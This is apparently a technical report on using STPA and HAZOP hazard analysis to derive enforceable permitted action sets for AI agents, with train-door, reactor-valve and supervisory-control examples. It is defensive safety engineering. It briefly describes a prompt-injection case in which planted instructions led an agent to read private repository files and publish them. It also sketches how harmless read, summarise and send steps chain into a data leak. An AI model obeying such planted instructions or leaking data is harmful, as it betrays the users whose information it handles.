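# Deriving permitted action sets for AI agents from hazard analysis (STPA and HAZOP)

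## The claim, the two methods and the conditions the claim needs

Hazard analysis is the branch of safety engineering that studies how a system could cause harm before it does. Engineers in aviation, rail and the chemical industry use it to decide which safeguards a design needs. Researchers have begun to apply it to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. They could use it to list the actions an agent is permitted to take. The two main candidate methods for this are System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and the Hazard and Operability study (HAZOP).

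### An agent with three actions

An AI agent might be able to read a file, summarise it and send a message. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes such agents as working in a loop, in which the model plans, decides whether to call a tool, and uses any result in its next round of planning. A tool call is a request to run one tool with particular arguments, such as "send" with a recipient and a text.

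Each of the three actions is harmless by itself. Reading a file changes nothing outside the agent, summarising only produces text, and sending messages is routine. But if the agent reads a file of salaries, summarises it and sends the summary outside the company, it has leaked private data. Doshi and colleagues attribute the risks of agents more to combinations like this than to single tool calls. They cite a GitHub case in which planted instructions led an agent to read sensitive files in a private repository and publish their contents in a public code change.

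A loss is an outcome that the people affected by the system find unacceptable, in this case the disclosure of the salaries. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. Salary data in an outside mailbox are a hazard even if the recipient never opens the message. A hazardous sequence is a series of actions that puts the system in a hazardous state, even if each action is harmless by itself.

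The permitted action set lists the actions an agent may take, with the arguments and contexts allowed for each. For example, an entry could be "send to a colleague, if no private file has been open in this session", but not "send" alone. The enforcement point is the component outside the agent that checks each action before it takes effect. Doshi and colleagues want it outside the agent so that safety does not depend on the model following its rules.

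### The claim

The rules of a permitted action set divide all possible sequences of actions into those they allow and those they do not. Let P be the set of sequences that the rules allow, and H the set of hazardous sequences. The claim that a hazard analysis would have to support is

P ∩ H = ∅

In words, the two sets have no member in common.

If the file agent's rules always allow all three actions, the claim is false. The sequence "read the salaries, summarise, send to an outsider" is in P because the rules allow each step, and in H because it ends in a hazard. Checking the actions one at a time would not reveal this.

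*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives a rule for almost exactly this case: no Send after a FileRead. The checker has two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in "no file read" and allows every action. Once the program reads a file, the checker switches to "file read", where it still allows every action except a Send, and halts the program if it attempts one. Under this rule, P contains no sequence in which a message follows a read, so no file can leak in a message.

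But the rule also stops the agent from doing its job, since it can never send a summary of anything it has read. Schneider points out that a rule stricter than the intended policy still enforces that policy but blocks harmless executions, and that the extreme case is a rule that allows no execution at all. The claim is trivially true of an empty permitted set and becomes interesting only when the set still lets the agent finish its task. A finer rule might allow a message after a read if the file is public or the recipient has a right to its contents. Such a rule is more useful, but the enforcement point then needs information about which files are public and who has a right to each file's contents.

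Checkers of this type also cannot enforce every policy. Whether a summary discloses something about a file depends on what the agent would have sent if the file had said something else. Schneider shows that a mechanism that observes only a single run cannot enforce a ban on such disclosure exactly, because whether a run complies depends on other possible runs. It can only enforce a stricter policy, such as a ban on sending after reading. The policies a monitor can enforce are "safety properties", meaning that any violation happens at an identifiable step and can be recognised from the run up to that step. Basin et al. (2012) restate this as two requirements: the sequence of actions must suffice to decide whether a run complies, and every opening part of a compliant run must also comply.

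The claim covers every sequence in P, however unlikely, so it does not depend on what the model tends to do or on whether an attacker has influenced it. It also covers sequences the agent has never produced, whereas a thousand test runs without a leak are evidence about the sequences the agent usually produces.

A permitted action set does not prevent harm from inaction. For example, an agent might read a file that mentions a deadline tomorrow and send nothing. No rule about what the agent may do prevents this. In Schneider's example from electronic commerce, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken payment from doing anything other than delivering the service, but it cannot guarantee delivery, because the seller can stop acting altogether. Preventing such hazards requires rules that make an action mandatory, and a permitted action set contains none.

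### STPA

STPA looks for hazards in the commands and feedback that pass between controllers and what they control. The standard introduction, the handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018), starts from the idea that accidents can happen when components that all work as specified interact unsafely. One of its examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. Deploying the landing legs produced false sensor signals, which engineers expected but the software requirements did not mention. The software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. The file agent's leak is similar because every tool does what its designers intended.

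The analysis has four steps.

In the first step, the analysts define losses and hazards. They ask the people with a stake in the system what they value and turn each value into a loss. For the file agent, L-1 could be the disclosure of private information and L-2 a missed deadline. They then name the system states that would lead to these losses in a worst-case environment. A hazard must be a state that the designers never want. Leveson and Thomas exclude "aircraft in flight" for this reason, although a flying aircraft can obviously crash. For the agent, two hazards will do:

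- H-1: Private text is in a place where someone without a right to it can read it [L-1].
- H-2: The user does not have the contents of an urgent file in time to act on them [L-2].

The second step produces the control structure, a model of who commands what and what feedback comes back. In the example, the user instructs the agent, the agent issues commands to the file store and the mail system, and both return results. These commands are called control actions, and for an AI agent they are usually tool calls. Every controller also has a process model, which is its beliefs about the state of what it controls, and these beliefs can be wrong. Leveson and Thomas warn that the arrows in the diagram do not imply obedience, so an arrow from user to agent means only that the user can give instructions, which the agent may not follow.

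In the third step, which matters most for permissions, the analysts examine each control action for unsafe control actions (UCAs). A UCA is a control action that leads to a hazard in a particular context because it is provided, withheld, mistimed or applied for the wrong length of time. The table shows Leveson and Thomas's examples of these four types for an automatic aircraft brake, with counterparts for the file agent.

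| Type of UCA | Automatic aircraft brake | File agent |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not provide the action | No braking during the landing roll, although the system is armed | No message, although the file sets a deadline for tomorrow [H-2] |
| The controller provides the action | Braking during a normal take-off | A summary of a private file goes to an outside address [H-1] |
| The action comes too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts too late after touchdown | The message goes out before the agent has made the summary, with the full file as its text [H-1] |
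| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | Reading ends before the paragraph with the deadline [H-2] |

The last row applies only to actions with a duration. Sending a message has none, but reading a long file does.

A complete UCA names the controller, the type, the control action, the context and the hazard. An example is "The agent provides a send to an outside address while its input contains text from a private file [H-1]." The context is necessary because engineers would leave out an action that was always unsafe. The analysts also need to consider the action's arguments, because the brake can act at the right moment with too little force, and a message can go out at the right moment to the wrong person. They then invert each UCA to get a constraint, in this case "The agent must not send to an outside address while its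 input contains text from a private file." They keep a UCA on the list even if a safeguard already exists, because in STPA they assume the worst case and the safeguard may not work.

The four types also fit software built around language models fairly well. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies them to a tool that uses a language model to carry out hazard analyses. The hazards the paper reports include a model call that is not logged and a report that is emailed while validation errors are unresolved.

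Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", meaning that there is no fifth way for a control action to be unsafe. This claim covers only the table's headings, so an analyst can use all four and still overlook an entry that belongs under one of them. Relative completeness is a different property, which a hazard list has when it contains every hazard expressible in a stated vocabulary.

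In the fourth step, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how a hazard could arise. Some scenarios explain why a controller would issue an unsafe control action. In the aircraft example, the wheel-speed signal can briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid function is working, so the brake controller wrongly registers that the aircraft has stopped and does not brake. Similarly, the file agent might treat a private file as public because of the file's name. Other scenarios explain how a control action that was safe when issued could be carried out incorrectly. For instance, the agent may address its message to an internal mailing list, and the mail system may deliver it to two outsiders who are on that list.

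### HAZOP

HAZOP is older and comes from the chemical industry. According to SCI's *Safety first* (2016), it began at the British company ICI in the early 1960s, when three people met three days a week for four months to study the design of a new phenol plant. They went through the whole process looking for possible deviations and their consequences. ICI refined the procedure and applied it to all its processes, but courses outside the company started only in 1974. Lawley published the first account of HAZOP that year, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *HAZOP*. Several industry guides followed, then an international standard, IEC 61882, in 2001. The International Electrotechnical Commission replaced this with a second edition, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016).

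A HAZOP study starts from the design intent, which is the behaviour that the designers want or have specified. A team of specialists from several disciplines divides the system into parts and describes the intent of each part through its properties, such as flow, temperature and pressure in a chemical plant. A part can also be a step in a procedure or a signal in a control system, so the method can also be used on software. The team then combines each property with a list of guidewords, which are short prompts such as "no", "more", "as well as" or "late" that suggest deviations from the intent. For example, "reverse" combined with "flow" suggests that the product runs backwards through the pipe. For every deviation that makes sense, the team discusses causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and records the result in a worksheet.

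Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, lists eleven guidewords, which he adapted from the 2001 edition of the standard. The right-hand column below applies them to one intended step of the file agent, "send the summary to the user".

| Guideword | Meaning | Deviation for the file agent |
|---|---|---|
| No | The intended result does not occur at all | No message goes out |
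| More | Quantitative increase | The agent sends the same message fifty times |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | The message breaks off after one line |
| As well as | The intended result occurs, with additions | The message also goes to an outside address |
| Part of | Only some of the intended result occurs | The summary arrives without the deadline |
| Reverse | The logical opposite occurs | Text from an incoming message reaches the agent and acts as an instruction |
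| Other than | Something quite different occurs | The agent sends the summary of another file |
| Early | Too early by the clock | The message goes out before the release date of an announcement |
| Late | Too late by the clock | The message arrives after the deadline |
| Before | Too early in the order of steps | The agent sends before it has summarised |
| After | Too late in the order of steps | The agent sends after the user has cancelled the request |

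The guidewords are meant to stimulate the team's imagination, and much depends on who is on the team. Guiochet notes that the choice of properties is very important because the rest of the study relies on it, and that results become questionable if the study's boundary is too wide or unclear.

STPA starts from losses and works down to commands, while HAZOP starts from the intended design and looks for ways behaviour could depart from it. The difference matters when the intended design is unsafe. If the designers of the file agent intended it to send any summary to any address the user names, then a leak at the user's request is not a deviation. Leveson and Thomas make this point about deviation-based techniques in general, arguing that an analyst cannot assume the specified functions are safe. A good HAZOP team may still raise the problem, but the guidewords do not prompt it to.

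STPA and IEC also define "hazard" differently. IEC defines it as a source of potential harm, which would include the salary file itself. In STPA, and in the rest of this report, the hazard is the state in which the file's contents have reached the wrong place.

### From findings to permissions

Both methods were built to find hazards. IEC states that working out how to treat the risks is not a primary objective of a HAZOP study, although the team should record recommendations for the designers where appropriate. STPA goes further by producing constraints on what a controller must and must not do, but a list of constraints is not yet a permitted action set.

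An incomplete list of hazards is still useful to someone searching for hazards, because each one found is a gain. But if the permitted set consists of everything the list does not forbid, each gap becomes a permission. Designers can instead permit only the combinations of action, arguments and context that the analysts examined and found free of the listed hazards, and have the enforcement point refuse everything else. An action that nobody thought of is then refused. This default does not protect against hazards that nobody thought of, because the analysts check each combination only against the listed hazards.

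The other reason is that constraints are written in ordinary language. Doshi and colleagues observe that a model has only some probability of interpreting such a requirement correctly, and that nobody can verify the requirement in that form. It has to become a symbolic specification, a condition that a program can evaluate. For the file agent, "private" would have to become a label on each file, and "its input contains text from" would have to become a record of what the agent has read.

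### The six conditions

Six conditions must hold if a hazard analysis is to show that a permitted action set excludes every hazardous sequence.

1. The analysis lists every relevant hazard. Rules derive from hazards, by way of UCAs or deviations, so a missing hazard produces no rule. If the analysts of the file agent think of leaks but not of the fact that a message can commit the company to a purchase, every such message stays permitted.

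2. The model contains every action and every condition that bears on those hazards. Schneider remarks that "no Send after FileRead" works only if "Send" includes all the ways of sending a message, some of which may lie deep inside the system. Conditions can be missing in the same way: if the model does not distinguish private from public files, no rule can do so.

3. The analysts judge each action correctly in each context. They may have the right actions and conditions in front of them and still reach the wrong verdict. They might, for instance, approve a message that gives only the average salary of a team, although in a team of two each member can work out the other's pay from it. For small systems, a context table, which lists every combination of the relevant conditions, can hold these verdicts.

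4. The rules cover sequences as well as single steps. One way to achieve this is to make the history part of the context, as in "no private file read so far". *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that enforces the order of tool calls. Its rules can refer to the outputs of earlier calls but not to those of current or future ones.

5. The enforcement point has the true context, and no action can bypass it. Leveson and Thomas insist that a UCA name the actual state of the system and not the controller's belief about it, so a rule derived from a UCA needs information about the actual state. As for bypassing, Schneider requires that the check receive every relevant step (complete mediation) and that the program under control be unable to alter the check (isolation).

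6. The system stays as it was when the analysts examined it. A new tool or a new member of a mailing list can make a correct rule wrong. Leveson and Thomas count control rules that become inadequate through change or degradation among the causes of UCAs, and IEC advises regular reviews of existing HAZOP studies for changes in the design intent or the hazards.

A proof by contradiction shows that these conditions are sufficient. Suppose that all six hold and the agent still completes a hazardous sequence. Some action brought the hazard about. In a physical system, this action may occur well before the hazard, as when a vehicle picks up so much speed that it can no longer brake in time. The hazard is on the list (condition 1), and the model contains the action and the circumstances that made it dangerous (condition 2). The analysts therefore saw this combination and marked it as hazardous (condition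 3). The rules forbid it, even if what made the action dangerous was an earlier action (condition 4). The enforcement point had the true context and the action could not take effect without passing through it, so it blocked the action (condition 5). The analysts' verdict still applied because the system in operation was the one they had examined (condition 6). The action therefore cannot have taken effect, which contradicts the assumption.

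The argument does not give probabilities. If one condition fails, the proof no longer applies, and the risk may be small or large.

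## Computing permitted commands for train doors and a reactor valve

A train-door controller has only a few commands, and whether each one is safe depends on a handful of facts. The six conditions are easier to meet in a closed system like this than for an AI agent. Thomas's MIT doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2013), uses train doors to show how engineers can turn UCAs into formal requirements.

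Until then, analysts found UCAs by thinking of examples of each of the four types. Thomas calls this ad hoc, since analysts can easily overlook a context. In his method, a program lists every combination of command and context, and engineers decide which are hazardous.

### The four parts of a UCA

Thomas writes each UCA, which he calls a hazardous control action, as four elements (SC, T, CA, Co):

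- SC is the source controller, which can issue the command.
- T is the type, which is either "provided" or "not provided".
- CA is the control action, or command.
- Co is the context in which providing or withholding the command is hazardous.

For example, "the door controller opens the doors while the train is moving" becomes (door controller, provided, open doors, train is moving).

Only two of STPA's four types of unsafe control action remain, providing a command and not providing it, because timing is described as part of the context and duration is handled with separate stop commands. For example, "the robotic arm captures the space vehicle too early" becomes "the robotic arm captures the space vehicle while its thrusters are on", so engineers know what to prevent. If a controller can stop a process, stopping it counts as a separate command. The door controller therefore has four commands: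 open, stop opening, close and stop closing. Doors that stop opening too soon are a case of "stop opening" in the wrong context.

A context consists of variables and their values. "Train motion" is a variable with the values "moving" and "stopped", and a complete context gives one value to each variable. The variables come from the hazards, of which the thesis lists three for the doors:

- H-1: The doors close on a person in the doorway.
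- H-2: The doors open when the train is moving or not in a station.
- H-3: Passengers or staff cannot get out during an emergency.

H-1 depends on whether someone is in the doorway, H-2 on the train's motion and position, and H-3 on whether there is an emergency. Each of these four variables has two values, so there are 2⁴ = 16 contexts.

In a larger system the relevant variables are less obvious, so Thomas arranges them in a hierarchy. One hazard of a machine that treats tumours with a proton beam is that the beam hits a part of the patient it must not hit. The top-level variables are the area about to be irradiated and the prohibited areas. The irradiated area depends on the beam's target and the patient's position, which in turn depends on where the table is and where the patient is on it. Engineers can break the variables down to individual motors and still trace each one back to the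 hazard.

The variables also determine what information a controller needs. A controller that cannot detect whether the train is moving cannot avoid opening the doors at the wrong time. An enforcement point needs the same information (condition 5).

### Generating the list and trimming it

The program needs a list of hazards, controllers, commands, variables and values. It then forms every combination of controller, command, type and context. For the doors, one controller, four commands, two types and 16 contexts give 1 × 4 × 2 × 16 = 128 candidates.

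Most of these candidates are harmless. A candidate is a UCA only if it can cause one of the listed hazards, and a program could check this only with a complete and accurate model of how every component behaves. Thomas points out that such a model rarely exists early in a design, and that models of physical components are approximations anyway. Engineers therefore judge the candidates themselves. They only have to remove the harmless ones, because the list already contains every UCA that the supplied terms can express.

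The list is thus a superset of the UCAs, but only relative to what the engineers supplied. If they leave out a command, no candidate contains it. If they leave out a hazard, they will remove candidates that lead to it, because those candidates look harmless. A missing value has a similar effect. Thomas gives the example of a door, for which engineers may list the states "open" and "closed" but overlook "partly open".

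The door example has a gap of this kind. Many trains have doors on both sides, but the four variables do not include which side the platform is on. At a station, "open doors" could therefore let passengers step out onto the track. H-2 does not cover this case either, since the train is stopped and in a station. Generating all 128 combinations does not help, because none of them specifies the platform side. Thomas acknowledges that the approach relies on the user to identify the relevant variables and values. The program ensures that engineers skip no combination within the model, but it cannot ensure that the hazards (condition 1) or the model (condition 2) are complete.

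### The train-door table

For each command, Thomas records the engineers' judgments in two context tables, one for providing the command and one for withholding it. The table below combines both for "open doors". Its last column follows from the two before it.

| Train | Emergency | Position | Doorway | Contexts | Is opening hazardous? | Is not opening hazardous? | Opening is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
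| Moving | Any | Any | Any | 8 | Yes | No | Forbidden |
| Stopped | Yes | Any | Any | 4 | No | Yes | Required |
| Stopped | No | At a platform | Person in it | 1 | No | Yes | Required |
| Stopped | No | At a platform | Clear | 1 | No | No | Permitted |
| Stopped | No | Not at a platform | Any | 2 | Yes | No | Forbidden |

In an emergency, passengers have to get out of a stopped train whether or not it is at a platform. Without an emergency, a closed door at a platform is hazardous only if it has trapped someone. Passengers who cannot leave at their station are inconvenienced, but the analysis does not list inconvenience as a hazard. Thomas notes that if it did, the closed door would count as hazardous in this case too.

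Some verdicts depend on assumptions. If a door has trapped someone and the train has stopped away from a platform, opening the door could let the person fall out, but keeping it closed leaves them trapped. Thomas assumes the door should stay closed while a crew member comes to help.

An emergency on a moving train is harder to judge. Thomas describes it as a conflict, because opening the doors exposes passengers to a fall and keeping them closed traps them with the fire. But in his table for withholding the command, he marks every moving train "not hazardous", with or without an emergency. The wording of H-3 would support the opposite verdict, since the passengers cannot get out. A program that checks the two tables for conflicts would miss this one, because it can only compare the verdicts engineers have entered. Thomas suggests changing the design so that passengers can move to other carriages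 and the brakes come on, which shortens the time the conflict lasts.

### Required and permitted commands

Thomas turns the tables into requirements with three functions, each of which is either true or false:

- HP(H, SC, CA, Co) is true if hazard H results when controller SC provides command CA in context Co.
- HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) is true if hazard H results when controller SC does not provide command CA in context Co.
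- R(SC, CA, Co) is true if controller SC is required to provide command CA in context Co.

HP and HNP contain the engineers' verdicts. R is the specification for the controller, and two rules link it to the verdicts for every hazard, controller, command and context:

HP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ ¬R(SC, CA, Co)

HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ R(SC, CA, Co)

Under the first rule, the specification must not require a command in contexts where providing it is hazardous. Under the second, it must require a command in contexts where withholding it is hazardous. A program can search the contexts and assign values to R that satisfy both rules.

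If HP and HNP are both true for the same command and context, no R can satisfy both rules, because R would have to be true and false at once. The hazards need not be the same, so the program checks for every pair of hazards H₁ and H₂ that

HP(H₁, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ ¬HNP(H₂, SC, CA, Co)

If providing and withholding a command are both hazardous in the same context, the controller has no safe option there. Thomas distinguishes two cases. If the two choices lead to different hazards, two safety goals conflict, and engineers can sometimes resolve the conflict by ranking the hazards. If both choices lead to the same hazard, the design has a fundamental flaw.

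R does not state which commands are permitted. A command can be harmless in a context without being required there, and a permitted action set should include it. The thesis does not define such a set, but it follows from HP alone:

SC may provide CA in Co ⇔ HP(H, SC, CA, Co) is false for every H

The first rule guarantees that every required command is also permitted, but a permitted command need not be required. For the doors, opening is permitted in six of the 16 contexts and required in five of those. The other permitted context, an ordinary stop at a platform with nobody in the doorway, is the most common in practice. A controller that opened the doors only when safety required it would keep them shut at these stops.

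To deal with this, Thomas adds a function FP, which is true where the system needs a command to do its job. FP also implies R, so the final specification requires the doors to open at platforms. If FP and HP are both true, the system needs a command that is forbidden as unsafe. Comparing FP and HP is a useful way to test whether a permitted action set still lets the agent finish its task.

A permitted action set cannot prevent harm from inaction, so an enforcement point that only refuses commands can enforce the first rule but not the second. It also cannot prevent a command from coming too late. For example, one UCA that Thomas lists is the doors opening more than a set number of seconds after the train stops in an emergency. To prevent this, some component has to issue the command itself.

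### The steam valve

The thesis applies the same procedure to the main steam isolation valve in a nuclear power plant. In a pressurised water reactor, radioactive coolant carries heat from the reactor to a steam generator. There, the heat passes through tube walls into a separate water circuit, which produces steam for the turbine. The valve is on the pipe that carries this steam away from the generator, and it is open in normal operation.

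The valve must close if a tube in the steam generator ruptures, the pipe that supplies water to the generator leaks, or the steam pipe leaks. But closing it stops the normal removal of heat from the reactor, so other systems must provide enough cooling. The decision therefore depends on four yes-or-no conditions, the three faults and whether the other systems are adequate, which again gives 16 contexts.

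Thomas lists four hazards: release of radioactive material (H-1), too high a reactor temperature (H-2), operation of equipment beyond its limits (H-3) and a reactor shutdown (H-4). His two tables have 16 numbered rows each, which fall into four groups:

| Rows | Faults | Other cooling | Is closing hazardous? | Is leaving it open hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Adequate | Yes (H-4) | No |
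| 2 to 8 | One or more | Adequate | No | Yes |
| 9 | None | Inadequate | Yes (H-2, H-4) | No |
| 10 to 16 | One or more | Inadequate | Yes (H-1 to H-4) | Yes (at least H-2 and H-3) |

In rows 1 and 9 there is no fault, so closing the valve shuts down the reactor unnecessarily. In rows 2 to 8 the valve should close, because there is a fault and the other systems can take over the cooling. In rows 10 to 16 both options are hazardous. Closing the valve removes cooling that the reactor needs, while leaving it open lets a leak continue or radioactive coolant spread.

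Ranking the hazards would not settle these seven rows, because each has H-2 and H-3 on both sides. Under the thesis's distinction, these rows point to a fundamental flaw in the design. The table also records only whether a hazard can occur, but the choice depends on how severe it would be and how soon it would occur.

Thomas discussed the rows with nuclear engineers and regulators, and reports that earlier safety analyses may not have covered them for this valve. The group settled them by assumption. In row 10, where only a tube has ruptured, they assumed the valve should stay open. This keeps as much cooling as possible but contaminates the second circuit and eventually requires expensive repairs. In rows 11 to 16, at least one pipe leaks and an open valve could let the steam generator lose its water, so they assumed the valve should close. Thomas describes this as a temporary measure and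 asks experts to review both assumptions.

With these decisions, the specification requires the valve to close if either pipe leaks, or if a tube has ruptured and the other cooling is adequate. These conditions cover 13 of the 16 contexts. Thomas found that existing valve controllers do not take the other cooling systems into account and may close the valve after any rupture.

The systematic table thus led to a question that experienced engineers may have missed. But it did not produce a permitted set that excludes every hazard. If the set contains only commands without an HP entry, it permits closing only in rows 2 to 8. The valve stays open in rows 10 to 16, which is also hazardous. If the set follows the group's assumptions instead, it permits closing in six contexts that the engineers themselves marked as hazardous. That may well still be the best available choice.

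In rows 2 to 8, closing the valve too early can damage the equipment. After a tube rupture, the pressure in the steam generator has to fall first, and closing the valve before then makes pressure and temperature rise. Thomas records this in a separate column for commands that come too early, but pressure is not one of the four conditions, so a permitted set built from the main column would allow the valve to close at once. Engineers can prevent this by adding "pressure is still high" to the context, just as "too early" became "while its thrusters are on" for the space vehicle.

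The plant also shows that an enforcement point needs the right information as well as the right location. Four controllers can order the valve to close, including the human operator and the automatic protection system. All their commands pass through one priority module, which decides which of them reach the valve and would therefore be a natural place to check permissions. However, the module gets its feedback from a sensor that measures torque on the valve to detect whether it has closed, and that sensor does not measure pressure, temperature or steam flow. The module would need more information to apply the table.

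### From single steps to sequences

A context table judges one command at a time, whereas the claim about a permitted set concerns whole sequences. A mathematical induction can connect the two. Let S be a set of system states, none of which is a hazard. The argument needs four things:

1. The system starts in a state in S.
2. From every state in S, every permitted action leads to a state in S.
3. From every state in S, every outside event leads to a state in S. An outside event is any change that the rules cannot prevent.
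4. In every state in S, the controller has at least one safe choice. Waiting counts if it is safe.

The system starts in S. Suppose it is still in S after n steps. The next step is either a permitted action or an outside event, and both lead to a state in S, so the system is also in S after n + 1 steps. By induction, it is in S after any number of steps. Since S contains no hazardous states, no sequence of steps that the rules allow can reach one.

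The proof uses only the first three requirements. The fourth guards against states in which the rules permit no command, so the model has no next step. A hot reactor would keep heating up in such a state, even though the state is harmless in the model.

The train doors show how a table with correct verdicts can fail this test. A train that stops only at platforms, with no emergencies and nobody in the doorway, has four states: stopped with closed doors, stopped with open doors, moving with closed doors and moving with open doors. Only the last is a hazard. The door table permits opening whenever the train is stopped, which never leads directly to the hazard. But the train can then depart with its doors open, even though the door controller has issued only permitted commands. Departure is an outside event for this controller, so the third requirement fails.

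One solution is to have the rules cover departure and forbid it while the doors are open. S then consists of the three harmless states, and all four requirements hold. If nothing can prevent the train from departing, S cannot include "stopped with open doors", because one outside event can turn that state into a hazard. Opening the doors would then lead out of S, so the rules must forbid it in every state. The train would be safe but useless, and passengers could not get out in an emergency.

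The verdict "not hazardous" in a table therefore has to mean that the next state is in S, from which the rules can still prevent every hazard, and not only that the next state is itself harmless. Engineers may take this into account when they fill in a table, but the columns don't require it.

The test shows that no set of permitted commands for the reactor valve can by itself keep the plant out of every listed hazard, unless engineers show that inadequacy of the other cooling systems and a tube rupture cannot both happen. The plant starts in row 1, with no fault and adequate cooling. If the other cooling systems become inadequate, it moves to row 9, where leaving the valve open is the only safe choice. If a tube then ruptures, it moves to row 10, where both choices are hazardous. The valve controller can prevent neither event, so row 9 cannot belong to S, and neither can row 1, the plant's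 normal state. Other controllers could help, for example by shutting down the reactor as soon as the other cooling systems become inadequate, but the thesis counts a shutdown as a hazard too.

The same method works for rules about the order of actions if the state includes the relevant history. For Schneider's rule against sending after reading, the two states are "no file read" and "file read". *Controller Synthesis* (Tabuada, 2013) outlines the general construction. An automaton that recognises forbidden beginnings of a sequence runs alongside the system, and a program computes the largest set of their combined states within which a controller can keep the system.

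### The least restrictive supervisor

Control theorists knew how to compute such rules long before the thesis. In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), Ramadge and Wonham describe a system by the sequences of events it can produce. They divide the events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable ones, such as a machine breakdown. The supervisor observes the events so far and decides which controllable events to disable next.

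Let L be the set of all sequences the system can produce without control, and K the set of sequences that engineers want to allow. Assume that every opening part of a sequence in K is also in K. Ramadge and Wonham call K controllable if the following holds: whenever a sequence in K can continue with an uncontrollable event, the longer sequence is also in K. With Σᵤ for the set of uncontrollable events, the condition is

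KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K

They prove that a supervisor can produce exactly a nonempty behaviour K if and only if K is controllable. Controllability corresponds to the third requirement of the induction. A train that may open its doors but cannot be kept from departing violates this requirement, because departure is an uncontrollable event that can follow the allowed sequence "open" and lead to a hazard.

If K is not controllable, the best approximation is its largest controllable subset, which exists because the union of any two controllable subsets of K is also controllable. The supervisor that produces this subset is the least restrictive one that stays within K, meaning that it allows every sequence any other such supervisor allows. If K contains every possible sequence that avoids a hazard, this subset is the largest P that a supervisor can enforce with P ∩ H = ∅. It may be empty, in which case no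 supervisor can keep the system safe.

For systems with finitely many states, a program can find this subset by starting with the behaviour the engineers want. It removes whatever an uncontrollable event could turn into a violation, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the door example, removing "stopped with open doors" is one such step. If m states describe the system and n describe the desired behaviour, the procedure ends after at most m × n rounds.

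Ramadge and Wonham illustrate the result with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The supervisor can open and close every door except one, which the cat can always use. The animals must never be in the same room, and it must always be possible for both to return to where they started. The two animals have 25 joint states, but the final supervisor needs only two states. When one animal leaves its starting room, the supervisor shuts the other in its own. This gives each animal as much freedom as the two constraints allow.

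The permitted set derived from HP also allows everything except what the engineers marked as hazardous, so it is the least restrictive set relative to their verdicts. The main difference is that Ramadge and Wonham's method uses a program to work out which steps lead to trouble later, which requires a model of every event and its effect. Thomas's method needs no such model, so it can be used early in a design, but the engineers have to foresee the later consequences themselves.

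A computed supervisor also has limits. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, explain that if the supervisor cannot see every event, there is in general no single least restrictive solution, so designers may have several incompatible options and no method for finding a good one. The models also grow quickly. Ten machines with five states each have 5¹⁰, or about ten million, joint states. Finally, a supervisor in this theory only disables events. Wonham and colleagues call it a supervisor because controllers usually force actions, although they add that the theory can represent forcing when necessary.

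More recent work applies the idea to AI controllers through "shields", which monitor the controller's actions at run time and intervene if they could compromise safety. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) point out that a conventional shield is designed for one fixed safety requirement and must be recomputed from scratch if that requirement changes. They propose shields that cover a set of requirements in advance and can switch between them during operation.

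### Large tables

Context tables also grow quickly, since each additional two-valued variable doubles the number of rows. The problem is far worse for software agents. Thomas devotes a chapter to keeping the work manageable.

Thomas's most important method is abstraction. A train emergency could be a fire, smoke or toxic gas, and giving each its own column would make the table four times as long as using one column for all three. Thomas uses a single column and defines an emergency as any condition that requires evacuation, because the doors should behave the same way in each case. Engineers can also treat a series of small commands as one large command. In a study of flight procedures, for example, they can analyse "execute the passing manoeuvre" before they look at what the pilots type into the autopilot.

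Abstraction is safe only if the verdict for a row holds for every situation the row covers. If only some of those situations are hazardous, engineers have to split the row or mark all of it as hazardous. Marking all of it keeps the permitted set safe but rules out actions in situations where they would be harmless, a trade-off that designers of robot monitors also face.

Speed can take infinitely many values, but the door analysis depends only on whether the speed is zero. Thomas divides such variables into a few ranges, which must together cover every value. Engineers can also merge rows that differ only in variables that don't affect the result. His table for not opening the doors covers 16 contexts in six rows, one of which stands for all eight contexts with a moving train.

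If a table remains large, engineers can write rules instead of judging each row. For the reactor valve, one rule could be that closing it while the other cooling is inadequate risks overheating the reactor. This rule fills in eight rows. A program then applies all the rules and reports any rows where they conflict or where none applies. Thomas reports that a few simple rules have been enough for tables with hundreds of rows.

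The last method connects these abstract tables to real sensors. A door controller, for example, has to infer from speed sensors whether the train is moving. Engineers define how each abstract variable depends on the sensor readings, and a program replaces the variables with the readings. The detailed door table in the thesis has ten inputs with two values each, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. That is too many to review usefully row by row, so the program simplifies the table into a short specification that experts can check.

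The definitions that link sensors to variables need as much scrutiny as the table. In the detailed door table, the train counts as moving if two speed sensors read "stopped" and the third reads "moving". This is the cautious choice when deciding whether the doors may open. But if the third sensor is faulty and there is toxic gas on board, the table no longer requires the doors to open, although the train has stopped and the passengers need to get out. Smoke detection can cause the opposite error. If smoke from a fire beside a stopped train drifts inside, the sensor reports an emergency, and the specification requires the doors to open towards the fire.

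## Deriving monitor rules for robots from HAZOP guidewords

The context tables for the train doors and the steam valve start from a handful of hazards that engineers already know. For a robot that helps patients out of a chair or shares a factory floor with workers, finding the hazards is a large part of the job. Researchers at LAAS-CNRS, a laboratory in Toulouse, have developed two methods that can be used together. HAZOP-UML applies guidewords to a description of the robot's tasks to find hazards. SMOF, the Safety Monitoring Framework, then turns some of these hazards into rules for a monitor, a separate device that can override the robot's main controller.

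### Guidewords for a walking aid

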